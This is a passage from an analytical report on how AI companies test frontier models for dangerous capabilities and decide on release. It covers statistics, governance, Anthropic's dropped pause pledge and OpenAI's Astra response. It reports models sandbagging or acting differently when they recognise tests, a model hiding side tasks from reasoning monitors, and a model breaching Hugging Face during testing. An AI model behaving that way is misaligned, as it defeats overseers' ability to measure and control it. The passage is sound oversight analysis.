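| Expert red-teaming | Have biosafety experts probe the model for dangerous help | Whether its ideas would impress a specialist | Whether a novice could get the same help |
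| Uplift study | Give people the same task with and without the model | Whether the model improves human performance | How other people, or newer models, would do |

### Getting the model's best performance

Researchers use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's full ability. The most obvious obstacle is refusal, because a model that declines every question about pathogens would score zero on a weapons test, however much it knew. Anthropic therefore also has "helpful-only" versions of its models, without safeguards. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a "railfree" version of the model, access to its unedited reasoning, and a guide to setting up the software the model works through.

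The result also depends on how many attempts the model gets. If a model has a 45% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 1 − 0.55³, or about 83%, chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. Real attempts are rarely independent, because a model often repeats its mistakes. A novice may also fail to recognise the right answer among three. Even so, a company that reports only first attempts could badly underestimate what an attacker could achieve by trying repeatedly.

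Even with good access, an evaluation can give an unclear result. METR tried to measure the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, but the answer depended heavily on how METR treated some of the model's runs.

### With and without the model

The strongest evidence of uplift comes from randomised trials, which randomly assign participants to work with or without the model. This makes it unlikely that one group does better merely because its members started out more skilled.

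*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in biology. In the trial, 153 novices did hands-on laboratory work, some with the help of large language models and some with only the internet. Earlier laboratory studies had ten or fewer participants or covered only short tasks. The researchers registered their design in advance and their statistical plan before learning who was in which group, so they could not pick a favourable measure afterwards. Independent adjudicators judged the results.

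The main measure was whether participants completed a core sequence of laboratory tasks. In the group with AI, 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% in the group without it. Leading models had been outscoring experts on written benchmarks in the same subjects. Evidently, a beginner can't automatically use what a model knows, because they have to ask the right questions and then carry out the answers over weeks of practical work.

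The trial is good evidence against a large uplift for novices, but not against a moderate one. If the groups were about equal in size, only four people succeeded in one and five in the other. A rough 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from about 10 percentage points worse to about 7 points better. A 7-point improvement would double the success rate, from 6.6% to over 13%.

The trial also tested models from mid-2025, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 more than a year later. Because the participants were novices, the trial provides little evidence about the well-resourced teams in Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. Trials take months to run and analyse, while companies now release models every few weeks, so a company that waited for a trial of each model would have replaced the model before the results arrived.

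### What a score of 9 out of 20 means

Most decisions therefore rest on quicker tests, which often have few tasks. Suppose a company sets a threshold at solving half of all tasks of a certain kind. It gives a model 20 such tasks, and the model solves 9, or 45%, so it appears to be below the threshold.

But the 20 tasks are only a sample, and another 20 might have suited the model better. A 95% interval shows how much this could matter. The method behind it produces a range that contains the true success rate in about 95 of every 100 tests. One standard version, the Wilson interval, is

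(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate (0.45), n is the number of tasks (20) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is about 26% to 66%. The threshold of 50% lies well inside that range, so the company cannot honestly report that the model is below it. The accurate finding is that the company cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. A model whose true rate was exactly 50% would score 9 or lower about 41% of the time.

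| Tasks solved | 95% interval | Finding against a threshold of half |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 20 | 11% to 47% | Ruled out |
| 6 of 20 | 15% to 52% | Cannot rule out |
| 9 of 20 | 26% to 66% | Cannot rule out |
| 14 of 20 | 48% to 85% | Cannot rule out, but not shown either |
| 15 of 20 | 53% to 89% | Ruled in |

In this example, a company could add a buffer, or safety margin, by applying safeguards unless the model solves 5 tasks or fewer. A model whose true success rate was 50% would then go without safeguards only about 2% of the time. The buffer would also cause false alarms, because a model with a true rate of 30%, well below the threshold, would still trigger the safeguards 58% of the time.

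The company could narrow the interval by running more tasks, but at the same success rate it would need roughly 400 before the upper end fell just below half. The interval also reflects only chance variation in which tasks were chosen. It doesn't account for testers failing to draw out the model's full ability, tasks that poorly resemble the real threat, or improvements users make to the model after release. These are reasons to leave a wider margin than the calculation alone requires.

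### Ruling a capability out, or acting without proof

A clear failure at one essential step can be enough to rule out a capability. If a model cannot troubleshoot a routine laboratory procedure, even when it has good tools and does not refuse, it probably cannot guide a novice through a weapons programme.

Showing that a model has a dangerous capability takes more evidence than ruling it out. Success on a proxy task shows that the model can remove one obstacle for an attacker, but the attacker may face several others. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to combine many tests and sources of evidence, because a single test is unlikely to be conclusive. It also concedes that nobody yet knows which combination is enough. Companies therefore rely on expert judgement to decide whether the evidence is sufficient.

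As models improve, companies more often find that they can neither rule out that a model has crossed a threshold nor prove that it has. A company can then treat the model as having crossed the threshold, as a precaution. OpenAI did this in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, and again in February 2026, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cybersecurity. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model met the High threshold but could not rule it out.

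In the wet-lab trial, models of the same period did not measurably help novices. This doesn't show that OpenAI's biology decision was too cautious, because the results still allowed for a moderate effect and came out more than half a year after the launch. Given what OpenAI knew in July 2025, a mistaken release could have helped someone make a weapon, which is a worse outcome than inconveniencing some biologists with an unnecessary precaution.

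Precaution makes the evidence harder for outsiders to follow, because "High" now covers both models that have shown a dangerous ability and models that only might have it. Once the safeguards are in place, a company also has less reason to pay for a study to determine whether a model has the ability.

### What Anthropic found for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, contains findings on weapons and research, and shows how much a finding can depend on earlier ones.

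On weapons, Anthropic wrote that it would "treat" Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, which concern known weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities, which concern novel ones. Its main evidence on CB-2 was that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across its tests and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. Anthropic concluded that these weaknesses limit the model's ability to stand in for scarce experts. It released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it already used on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, the general-access versions of its Mythos models.

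The comparison is only as reliable as Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5.1, which it held only "with some uncertainty". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also relied on an earlier model in July, beginning its risk findings by observing that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5. A long series of such comparisons could hide a large change, much as "risk creep" does between companies. Five successive gains of 10%, for example, compound to 61%. Anthropic reduced this danger for Opus 5.5 by checking for specific weaknesses as well as overall similarity.

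Anthropic also handled doubt differently at the two levels. It treats the model as over the CB-1 threshold, but it treated Mythos 5.1 as under the CB-2 threshold while admitting it was uncertain. That may well be right if the weaknesses are as serious as Anthropic believes, but it shows that companies do not always resolve doubt in the cautious direction.

Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 was "far from substituting" for its research scientists and engineers in automated research. Its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development that it could attribute to AI, though they did show a considerable effect. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

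Anthropic added that external testing was consistent with its finding. METR (2026) had tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks during 10 business days of access, to see whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research or whether AI had already done so during the model's development. But METR noted that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold, so the testing is a useful check on the model's abilities but only a limited check on Anthropic's determination.

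### The research finding seven weeks later

METR provided much more evidence on 5 November, when it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers had spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. They measured capability with an index that combines many benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that Anthropic's models had improved on this index at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

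As in the 9-out-of-20 case, the best estimate is just below the threshold of 2, but the interval extends well above it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but considered that figure very uncertain too.

METR warned that the index might exaggerate the real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check. The earlier period might also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look fast. METR gave little weight to an informal poll in which Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. The staff had put little effort into their answers, and making individuals more productive does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

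Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher, partly because it included models that Anthropic had not released. For most thresholds, a company can sensibly test the model it is about to sell, but the research threshold concerns the pace of the whole company, whose staff may already be using a better model.

On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it disclosed in a filing for its stock market listing that it had determined that the threshold was met (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Anthropic based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. The two statements are compatible because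 the threshold applies if Anthropic either observes a doubling or expects one.

Others thought Anthropic might have crossed the threshold months earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning. Others can't easily settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

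### Why the tests are losing their grip

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish them. A company then loses the easiest way to reassure people, which is to show that its model fails the test. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that Anthropic, in its August Risk Report, kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less conviction, because its best task-based tests had saturated. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, complained that Anthropic's tests of autonomy were fully saturated and that the company was "going on vibes".

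For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic replaced the old tests with other evidence, including a list of the model's shortcomings compared with human researchers, internal measures of research speed, and the trend in its capability index. This evidence bears more directly than a coding test on whether the model has crossed a threshold, but it is harder for an outsider to reproduce.

A company can also discount a worrying score because the test is saturated. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could plan and run a covert influence campaign. The score fell within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to be saturated and its targets were simulated people. Both are fair reasons to doubt that the model could manipulate real people, but neither is evidence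 that it couldn't. Under the standard OpenAI applied to ChatGPT agent, an inconclusive result would have been enough to trigger safeguards.

The simulated targets are one example of a proxy for real harm, and proxies can overstate or understate the risk. The wet-lab trial suggests that written biology tests overstate what a novice can do with a model. A test that gives a model one attempt and no tools may understate what a skilled team could do with it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends a closer assessment at its shared biology threshold, which can correct such errors if it includes people doing realistic work, but such studies are rare so far.

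Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, either by sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) or by behaving well only when observed. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

Anthropic has several ways of checking whether a model deliberately underperforms on dangerous-capability tests. For Claude Opus 4.6, it checked 1,000 transcripts of these tests for refusals and deliberate underperformance, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. It also suppressed the model's awareness of being tested and observed its behaviour. If this changes a model's behaviour, the ordinary results depended partly on the model knowing it was being tested. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no deliberate underperformance.

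These checks rely heavily on what a model writes while it works, and that record may become less reliable. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

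## Who decides on release, and how firmly is the company bound?

After a model is found to have crossed a threshold, someone still has to judge whether its safeguards are good enough for the company to release it, and someone else may have the power to overrule that judgement. Companies also write exceptions into their frameworks and can replace the frameworks altogether, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

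### How OpenAI decides

Under version 2 of OpenAI's framework, staff put a model's test results in a Capabilities Report. If the model has crossed a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report, which covers how the planned release could lead to severe harm, what protects against each possibility, how well those protections work, and how much risk remains.

Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or, if it finds the safeguards too weak, propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk.

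The group only advises, and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and members need reappointment after a year. Members who advise against a launch may therefore have been appointed by someone who wants it. The leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster".

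The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive. It can demand reports and review decisions, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. But a release does not need the committee's approval in advance. This matters most when OpenAI releases a model's weights, because it can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

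### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind decide

Anthropic leaves the decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. Internal experts draft a Risk Report, and colleagues look for gaps and weak arguments. The two officers then judge whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for plans to develop or deploy models. The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves relevant decisions about models and interprets the policy where its wording is unclear. The policy contains no procedure for a disagreement between the two officers.

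Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors, normally receive the Risk Report after the two officers have approved it. They have to approve it themselves only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a dangerous model is acceptable because rivals have dangerous models too. They can therefore veto the use of this argument, which is the easiest to abuse.

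| | OpenAI (version 2, April 2025) | Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the evidence | Staff, in Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | Internal experts, in Risk Reports |
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Staff reviewers, usually with some trusted outsiders |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a designated person | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
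| Who can stop a decision | The board, by reversing it | The board and the trust, by refusing approval when marginal risk is central |
| Who approves changes to the framework | Leadership, on the group's recommendation | The board, after consulting the trust |

The last row may matter as much as the others. OpenAI's chief executive can approve a weaker rule through the same process as a risky release, whereas Anthropic's chief executive needs the board's approval to weaken a rule.

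Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework allowed general release of a model at a critical level only after the appropriate governance body had found the safety case adequate. The bodies it named to review response plans included the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council and Google's Trust and Safety Compliance Council. Using committees makes it harder for one executive to force a release, but also for outsiders to know who was responsible. In September 2025 Google said it was extending safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for AI research.

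### What they must see before public release

OpenAI's standard for releasing a model at the High level is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company promised stronger requirements for what that phrase means in practice. It did not add a number. Instead, OpenAI expects staff to trace each plausible route to severe harm and show that at least one of three claims holds for it:

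- **Robustness:** malicious users cannot get the dangerous help, because the model refuses and withstands jailbreaks.
- **Usage monitoring:** if the model does help, people or automated monitors catch the user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale.
- **Trust-based access:** the people who can use the model will not misuse it in this way.

For each safeguard, staff choose a measure of how well it works and a level it must reach. They might record how much effort expert testers need to break through it, or how long the company takes to fix a newly discovered jailbreak.

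This replaced the method in OpenAI's first framework, which scored the model again with its safeguards switched on. OpenAI now calls that approach flawed. Under that method, a model that refuses every test question scores zero even if a simple jailbreak would get it to answer.

OpenAI also considers harm that a model might cause by itself. Staff can argue that the model cannot carry out long tasks alone, that it reliably follows human values or instructions, that monitoring would stop it, or that it lacks the access to do damage. Several of these arguments depend on the model behaving the same way in tests as it does in use.

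In its Risk Reports, Anthropic has to explain whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks. This lets decision-makers count the good a model might do, such as helping with medical research, but a large enough expected benefit could then outweigh a serious danger. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it is estimating the benefits of its own product.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, so most models come out between them. It promises a separate analysis only if a new model is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, so it can release a model that is slightly better than the last one without such an analysis.

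### What they must see before internal use

Under version 2, OpenAI requires much less before its own staff use a model. Until external release, a High rating mainly triggers security controls, and extra safeguards for large-scale internal use apply only in cybersecurity. A Critical rating also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI had not specified these when it wrote the framework, so the default was to halt further development until it had.

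Anthropic can start using a model internally before it tells the public about the risks. If it determines that such a model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The next Risk Report covers decisions to deploy such models internally and whether those decisions still look reasonable. This review can improve later decisions, but it comes too late to prevent any harm the model has already caused.

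### The rival clause

OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then adjust its requirements in that area, but only under three conditions:

1. OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It acknowledges the change publicly.
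3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

In an invented example, OpenAI's filters stop 99 of every 100 dangerous requests, and a rival then releases an equally capable model whose filters stop only 50. Attackers would use the rival's model, so OpenAI could reasonably loosen its filters to stop 90, which would spare many legitimate scientists from false alarms without helping attackers much.

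The third condition ties OpenAI's minimum to its rival's behaviour. If the rival's filters got worse and stopped only 20 requests in 100, OpenAI's minimum would fall to just above 20. If every developer had the same clause, the least careful one could lower the minimum for all of them. The first condition is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI decides for itself what counts as a meaningful increase in risk.

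Rivals can also affect a release without OpenAI using the clause, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it assesses safeguards. OpenAI promises to acknowledge publicly when it lowers its requirements, but it makes no such promise when the group judges existing safeguards sufficient because of a rival's model.

Anthropic permits a similar argument but makes it harder to use. If it considers the industry's absolute level of risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it has to explain how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It also promises to admit when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk others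 have already created. Google may also consider marginal risk when it judges the risk that remains after safeguards, but its wording has no comparable list of conditions.

### What "may" and "will" commit a company to

The word "may" can strengthen a framework by granting a power, as when OpenAI writes that its board may reverse a decision. It can also weaken one by making an action optional, as when a company writes that it may run a test.

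OpenAI has used the second kind of "may" in a document about its legal duties. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU code. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation, including for practices that go beyond the law. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, risk assessment "may take place" throughout a model's lifecycle, including after deployment, wording that would allow OpenAI never to reassess a released model.

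Anthropic's promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months is much firmer, because anyone can check whether the reports come out on time. A promise to make a "significant effort" is in between, because outsiders could tell if a company made no effort but would struggle to show that a real effort was too small.

Some of this caution is justified because safety testing changes quickly, and a company that promises a particular test may later have to run an obsolete one. But it should still be possible to tell when a company has broken a flexible promise. For example, a company could write, "We will reassess each released model at least once a year, by the best method we know." This would let it change methods but still require it to do the reassessments.

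Even a firmly worded commitment binds a company only until it revises its policy. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed four small departures from its first policy. In one, it finished a set of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It judged the risk from all four to be minimal and, in its new policy, extended the interval between tests to six months so that teams would not have to rush. The longer interval may have produced better tests, but it also shows that a company can respond to missing a voluntary deadline by extending it.

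### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

A much larger revision came on 24 February 2026. Until then, Anthropic's central promise, as written, did not depend on what its competitors did. In version 2.2, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. If the safeguards were not ready, the company would have to wait.

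Anthropic could always revise the policy, and earlier versions included warnings that the company might relax its requirements if other developers did not follow similar ones. But a reader could reasonably have taken the pledge as a promise to stop.

Version 3.0 removed that promise. In explaining the change, Anthropic reviewed its hopes for the original policy. It had wanted the policy to push its own staff to build safeguards, and it thought this had worked. To meet its standard for models that could help with weapons, it had developed filters for dangerous exchanges and activated them in May 2025. It had also hoped other companies would follow, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

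Anthropic's other hopes had mostly failed. It had expected that a model crossing a threshold would be a clear event that could persuade governments and rivals to act. Instead, it was in a "zone of ambiguity", where its tests could neither rule out a danger nor prove it. This uncertainty was enough reason for Anthropic to add safeguards to its own models, but a weak argument for everyone else to do the same. Meanwhile, the US federal government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth.

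Anthropic also worried that it could not meet its future requirements alone. It pointed to the highest level on RAND's security scale, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND had called that level "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to reach, but it thought this would betray the spirit of the policy.

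Anthropic chose to separate what it would do from what it thought the whole industry should do. At the threshold for novel weapons, for example, it recommends that developers present a strong argument that their models do not make even well-resourced attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require roughly level 4 on RAND's scale. Anthropic does not promise level 4 itself, and plans only to extend its existing protections to more kinds of request and to advise policymakers.

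The timing invites suspicion because Anthropic relaxed its commitments at about the point where they might have started to bind. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, the company wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed the old threshold for automated research. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to set out a case that it had mitigated the risks of misaligned models. The company was not simply avoiding that work, since it had already begun to publish reports on sabotage by its models without waiting for a definite finding. Anthropic says it wanted to restructure the policy before it reached the higher levels.

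### Roadmaps, Risk Reports and conditional promises

Anthropic put three main things in place of the old pledge.

The first is a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a list of public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic said it would grade its own progress but stressed that these were not hard commitments. The early goals included:

- starting "moonshot" research projects on protecting its models from the most capable attackers
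- finding weaknesses in its safeguards better than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to report them
- keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models
- proposing a "regulatory ladder" of policies that become stricter as risk increases

By 2 April, Anthropic had met its goals of launching the moonshot projects and completing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. It then replaced the first goal with more detailed goals for running the projects. This was an improvement, because launching a security project does not by itself improve security.

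Missing a goal in its Roadmap does not stop Anthropic from releasing a model, but the company has to disclose missed goals in its Risk Reports. It also says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it could not meet it. The Roadmap therefore puts pressure on Anthropic mainly through the risk of embarrassment, which may be effective while staff and journalists pay attention.

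The second replacement is the Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must state how much risk remains from each threat, whether it has crossed its thresholds, and, where relevant, whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry. It must also report changes and lapses in the safeguards it described previously. At least 200 employees receive the full text, which gives them a chance to object if the public version is misleading. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to the full text, but Anthropic narrowed access because the company had grown and some of the material was sensitive.

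The third replacement is a set of promises that depend on competitors. The first two rows of the table cover "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
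| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table leaves out the case of a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic promises no delay in that case, even though it gave that case as its reason for rewriting the policy. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing even where these promises do not apply, and it clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. The question had been whether Anthropic had promised to pause, since nobody doubted that it was free to.

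Uncertainty also favours Anthropic, because a promise to delay applies only when the company has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and it admits that it will often lack enough information to tell. Anthropic disclosed in November that it had met its research threshold, so whether it has to delay anything now depends largely on how it judges OpenAI, Google and others.

### Can one developer stop alone?

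Anthropic bases version 3.0 on an argument METR had raised in 2023, that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe. If others carried on, Anthropic reasons, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", while the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for. Semafor reported that one executive had told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". It also reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently expressed similar concerns about slowing down without help from regulators.

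Whether the argument holds depends on how rivals respond to a pause. Suppose three developers each add 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, for a total of about 6. If the careful one pauses and the other two become more reckless, the total rises to 7 if each of them now adds 3.5 points, but falls to 5 if each adds 2.5. The pause lowers the total risk as long as it adds less than 2 points to the two rivals' combined share. Nobody knows the real figures, and a company deciding whether to pause has a large financial interest in believing pessimistic estimates of how its rivals would respond.

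The example also leaves out a possible benefit of stopping. If a leading company stopped selling or training its best model, at great cost to itself, it would give governments strong evidence that it took the danger seriously. Anthropic once hoped its thresholds would have roughly that effect. A company that publishes a report on the danger but keeps going gives them weaker evidence.

Critics have questioned whether Anthropic is really a reluctant participant in the race. In a list of complaints that thezvi reproduced in October 2026, AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin described version 3.0 as abandoning unilateral commitments to slow or stop. He also listed $500 billion in deals for computing power and heavy spending on faster AI research. Together, these complaints suggest that Anthropic helps set the pace it says it cannot escape. Calvin also complained that Anthropic's separate framework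 for legal compliance has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

In his reply, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, treated the computing deals and research spending as ordinary business and defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility, according to thezvi's summary. He argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry far more effectively if it is at the frontier. He also listed choices that had cost the company money, including strict biological filters that frustrate legitimate scientists. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, and Amodei thought this delay had probably lost it a significant part of a several-month lead.

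That example supports both sides. It shows that Anthropic sometimes holds back without a binding pledge. It also weakens the case against unilateral commitments, because it shows that a company can delay a general release for four months on its own and remain at the frontier. But a short delay with limited access for partners is a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended halt in training, so the example does not prove that Anthropic could have kept the old promise at the higher levels.

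GovAI, a research organisation, gave a more favourable assessment of version 3.0. On balance, it preferred a company to be honest about its limits rather than make commitments it would not keep. It valued the Roadmap and Risk Reports for their transparency, though it noted that both still rely largely on the company's own account. It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding anything in return.

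GovAI is right that a promise the company expects to break is worse than no promise, because others may rely on it. But Anthropic could have been honest and still kept a duty to pause for a fixed period, such as 60 days, whenever it crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards. It could have used that time to show its evidence to governments and competitors. A limited pause would not have left it permanently behind.

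### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

In early August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August it announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin reported that much of the text dated from 2023 and no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building.

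The announcement also came after an unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI said the changes were not solely a response to that incident, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. But the breach exposed a weakness in the framework, because most of OpenAI's requirements below the Critical level apply when it releases a model, and this model harmed another company before any release decision.

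OpenAI had also fallen behind its own timetable. In April 2025, it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. OpenAI strengthened its security before it placed Astra at that level in September 2026, but the framework still contained no Critical standard for outsiders to compare those measures against.

Since then OpenAI has described new practices one at a time. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its actions. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star" because the new abilities that emerge as models improve make it hard to match the rigour of aviation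 or nuclear power.

By November the company had made safety cases part of its daily operations. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must link to an approved safety case. This requirement will provide little protection if approval becomes routine, so its value depends on who approves the cases and how often they reject one.

On 18 November, OpenAI explained how these checks fit together. It now divides a model's life into three stages, and a model needs a safety review to move from one to the next:

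1. **Research:** OpenAI trains and tests the model in isolated environments. It looks for evidence that the model behaves as intended, but does not yet rely on that behaviour to prevent harm.
2. **Internal deployment:** employees use the model for practical work. It gains broader access, so its behaviour and the controls around it matter more.
3. **External deployment:** the model becomes available to people and organisations outside the company.

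At each stage, OpenAI assesses whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access. A model now has to pass a review before OpenAI's own staff can use it for ordinary work, which closes much of the gap that the Hugging Face breach exposed.

OpenAI was less definite about who conducts the reviews. It wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee. Under version 2, the group reviews the reports for every deployment the framework covers. Since there are now more reviews than before, OpenAI may only mean that minor decisions do not need the group's attention. But the wording also allows it to skip the group for a major decision.

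OpenAI appears not to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by mid-November, three months after it announced the rewrite. In late September it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". Until it finishes, some of its strictest rules exist only in blog posts and internal systems. OpenAI could drop one of them without changing the framework, and outsiders might not notice.

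## What have companies done when their models reached a threshold?

When a company has disclosed that a model reached a threshold, or might have, it has usually released the model with stronger safeguards. In some cases it has also allowed only chosen customers to use the model, or paused work for a few weeks. Most of the public record comes from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Claude Opus 4 and Anthropic's level 3

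Anthropic activated its level 3 protections for the first time for Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. Evaluators had found that the model might help novices build biological weapons, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic's policy required stronger protections for such a model.

In 2023, Anthropic promised to write the tests for level 4 before it trained a level 3 model, but it had dropped that promise by the time it released Opus 4. The policy then in force described level 4 capabilities in broad terms and did not include the tests. Anthropic told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had changed how the levels worked in October 2024. A marked-up copy of the policy on its website showed the change, but the main list of revisions did not mention it. The release therefore appeared to comply with the policy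 in force but to break the 2023 promise.

### GPT-6 Astra, from first doubts to release

OpenAI has published more about its decisions on GPT-6 Astra than most companies publish about any model. After a few days of internal tests, it concluded on 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Companies usually disclose such findings in the system card when they release a model, but Astra's release was still almost four weeks away.

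OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new, stricter security controls. These included isolated testing environments, limits on the model's access to networks and tools, and stronger encryption of its weights. OpenAI also began to monitor Astra's reasoning whenever it acted as an agent, including during training, so that security staff could interrupt dangerous activity. OpenAI planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

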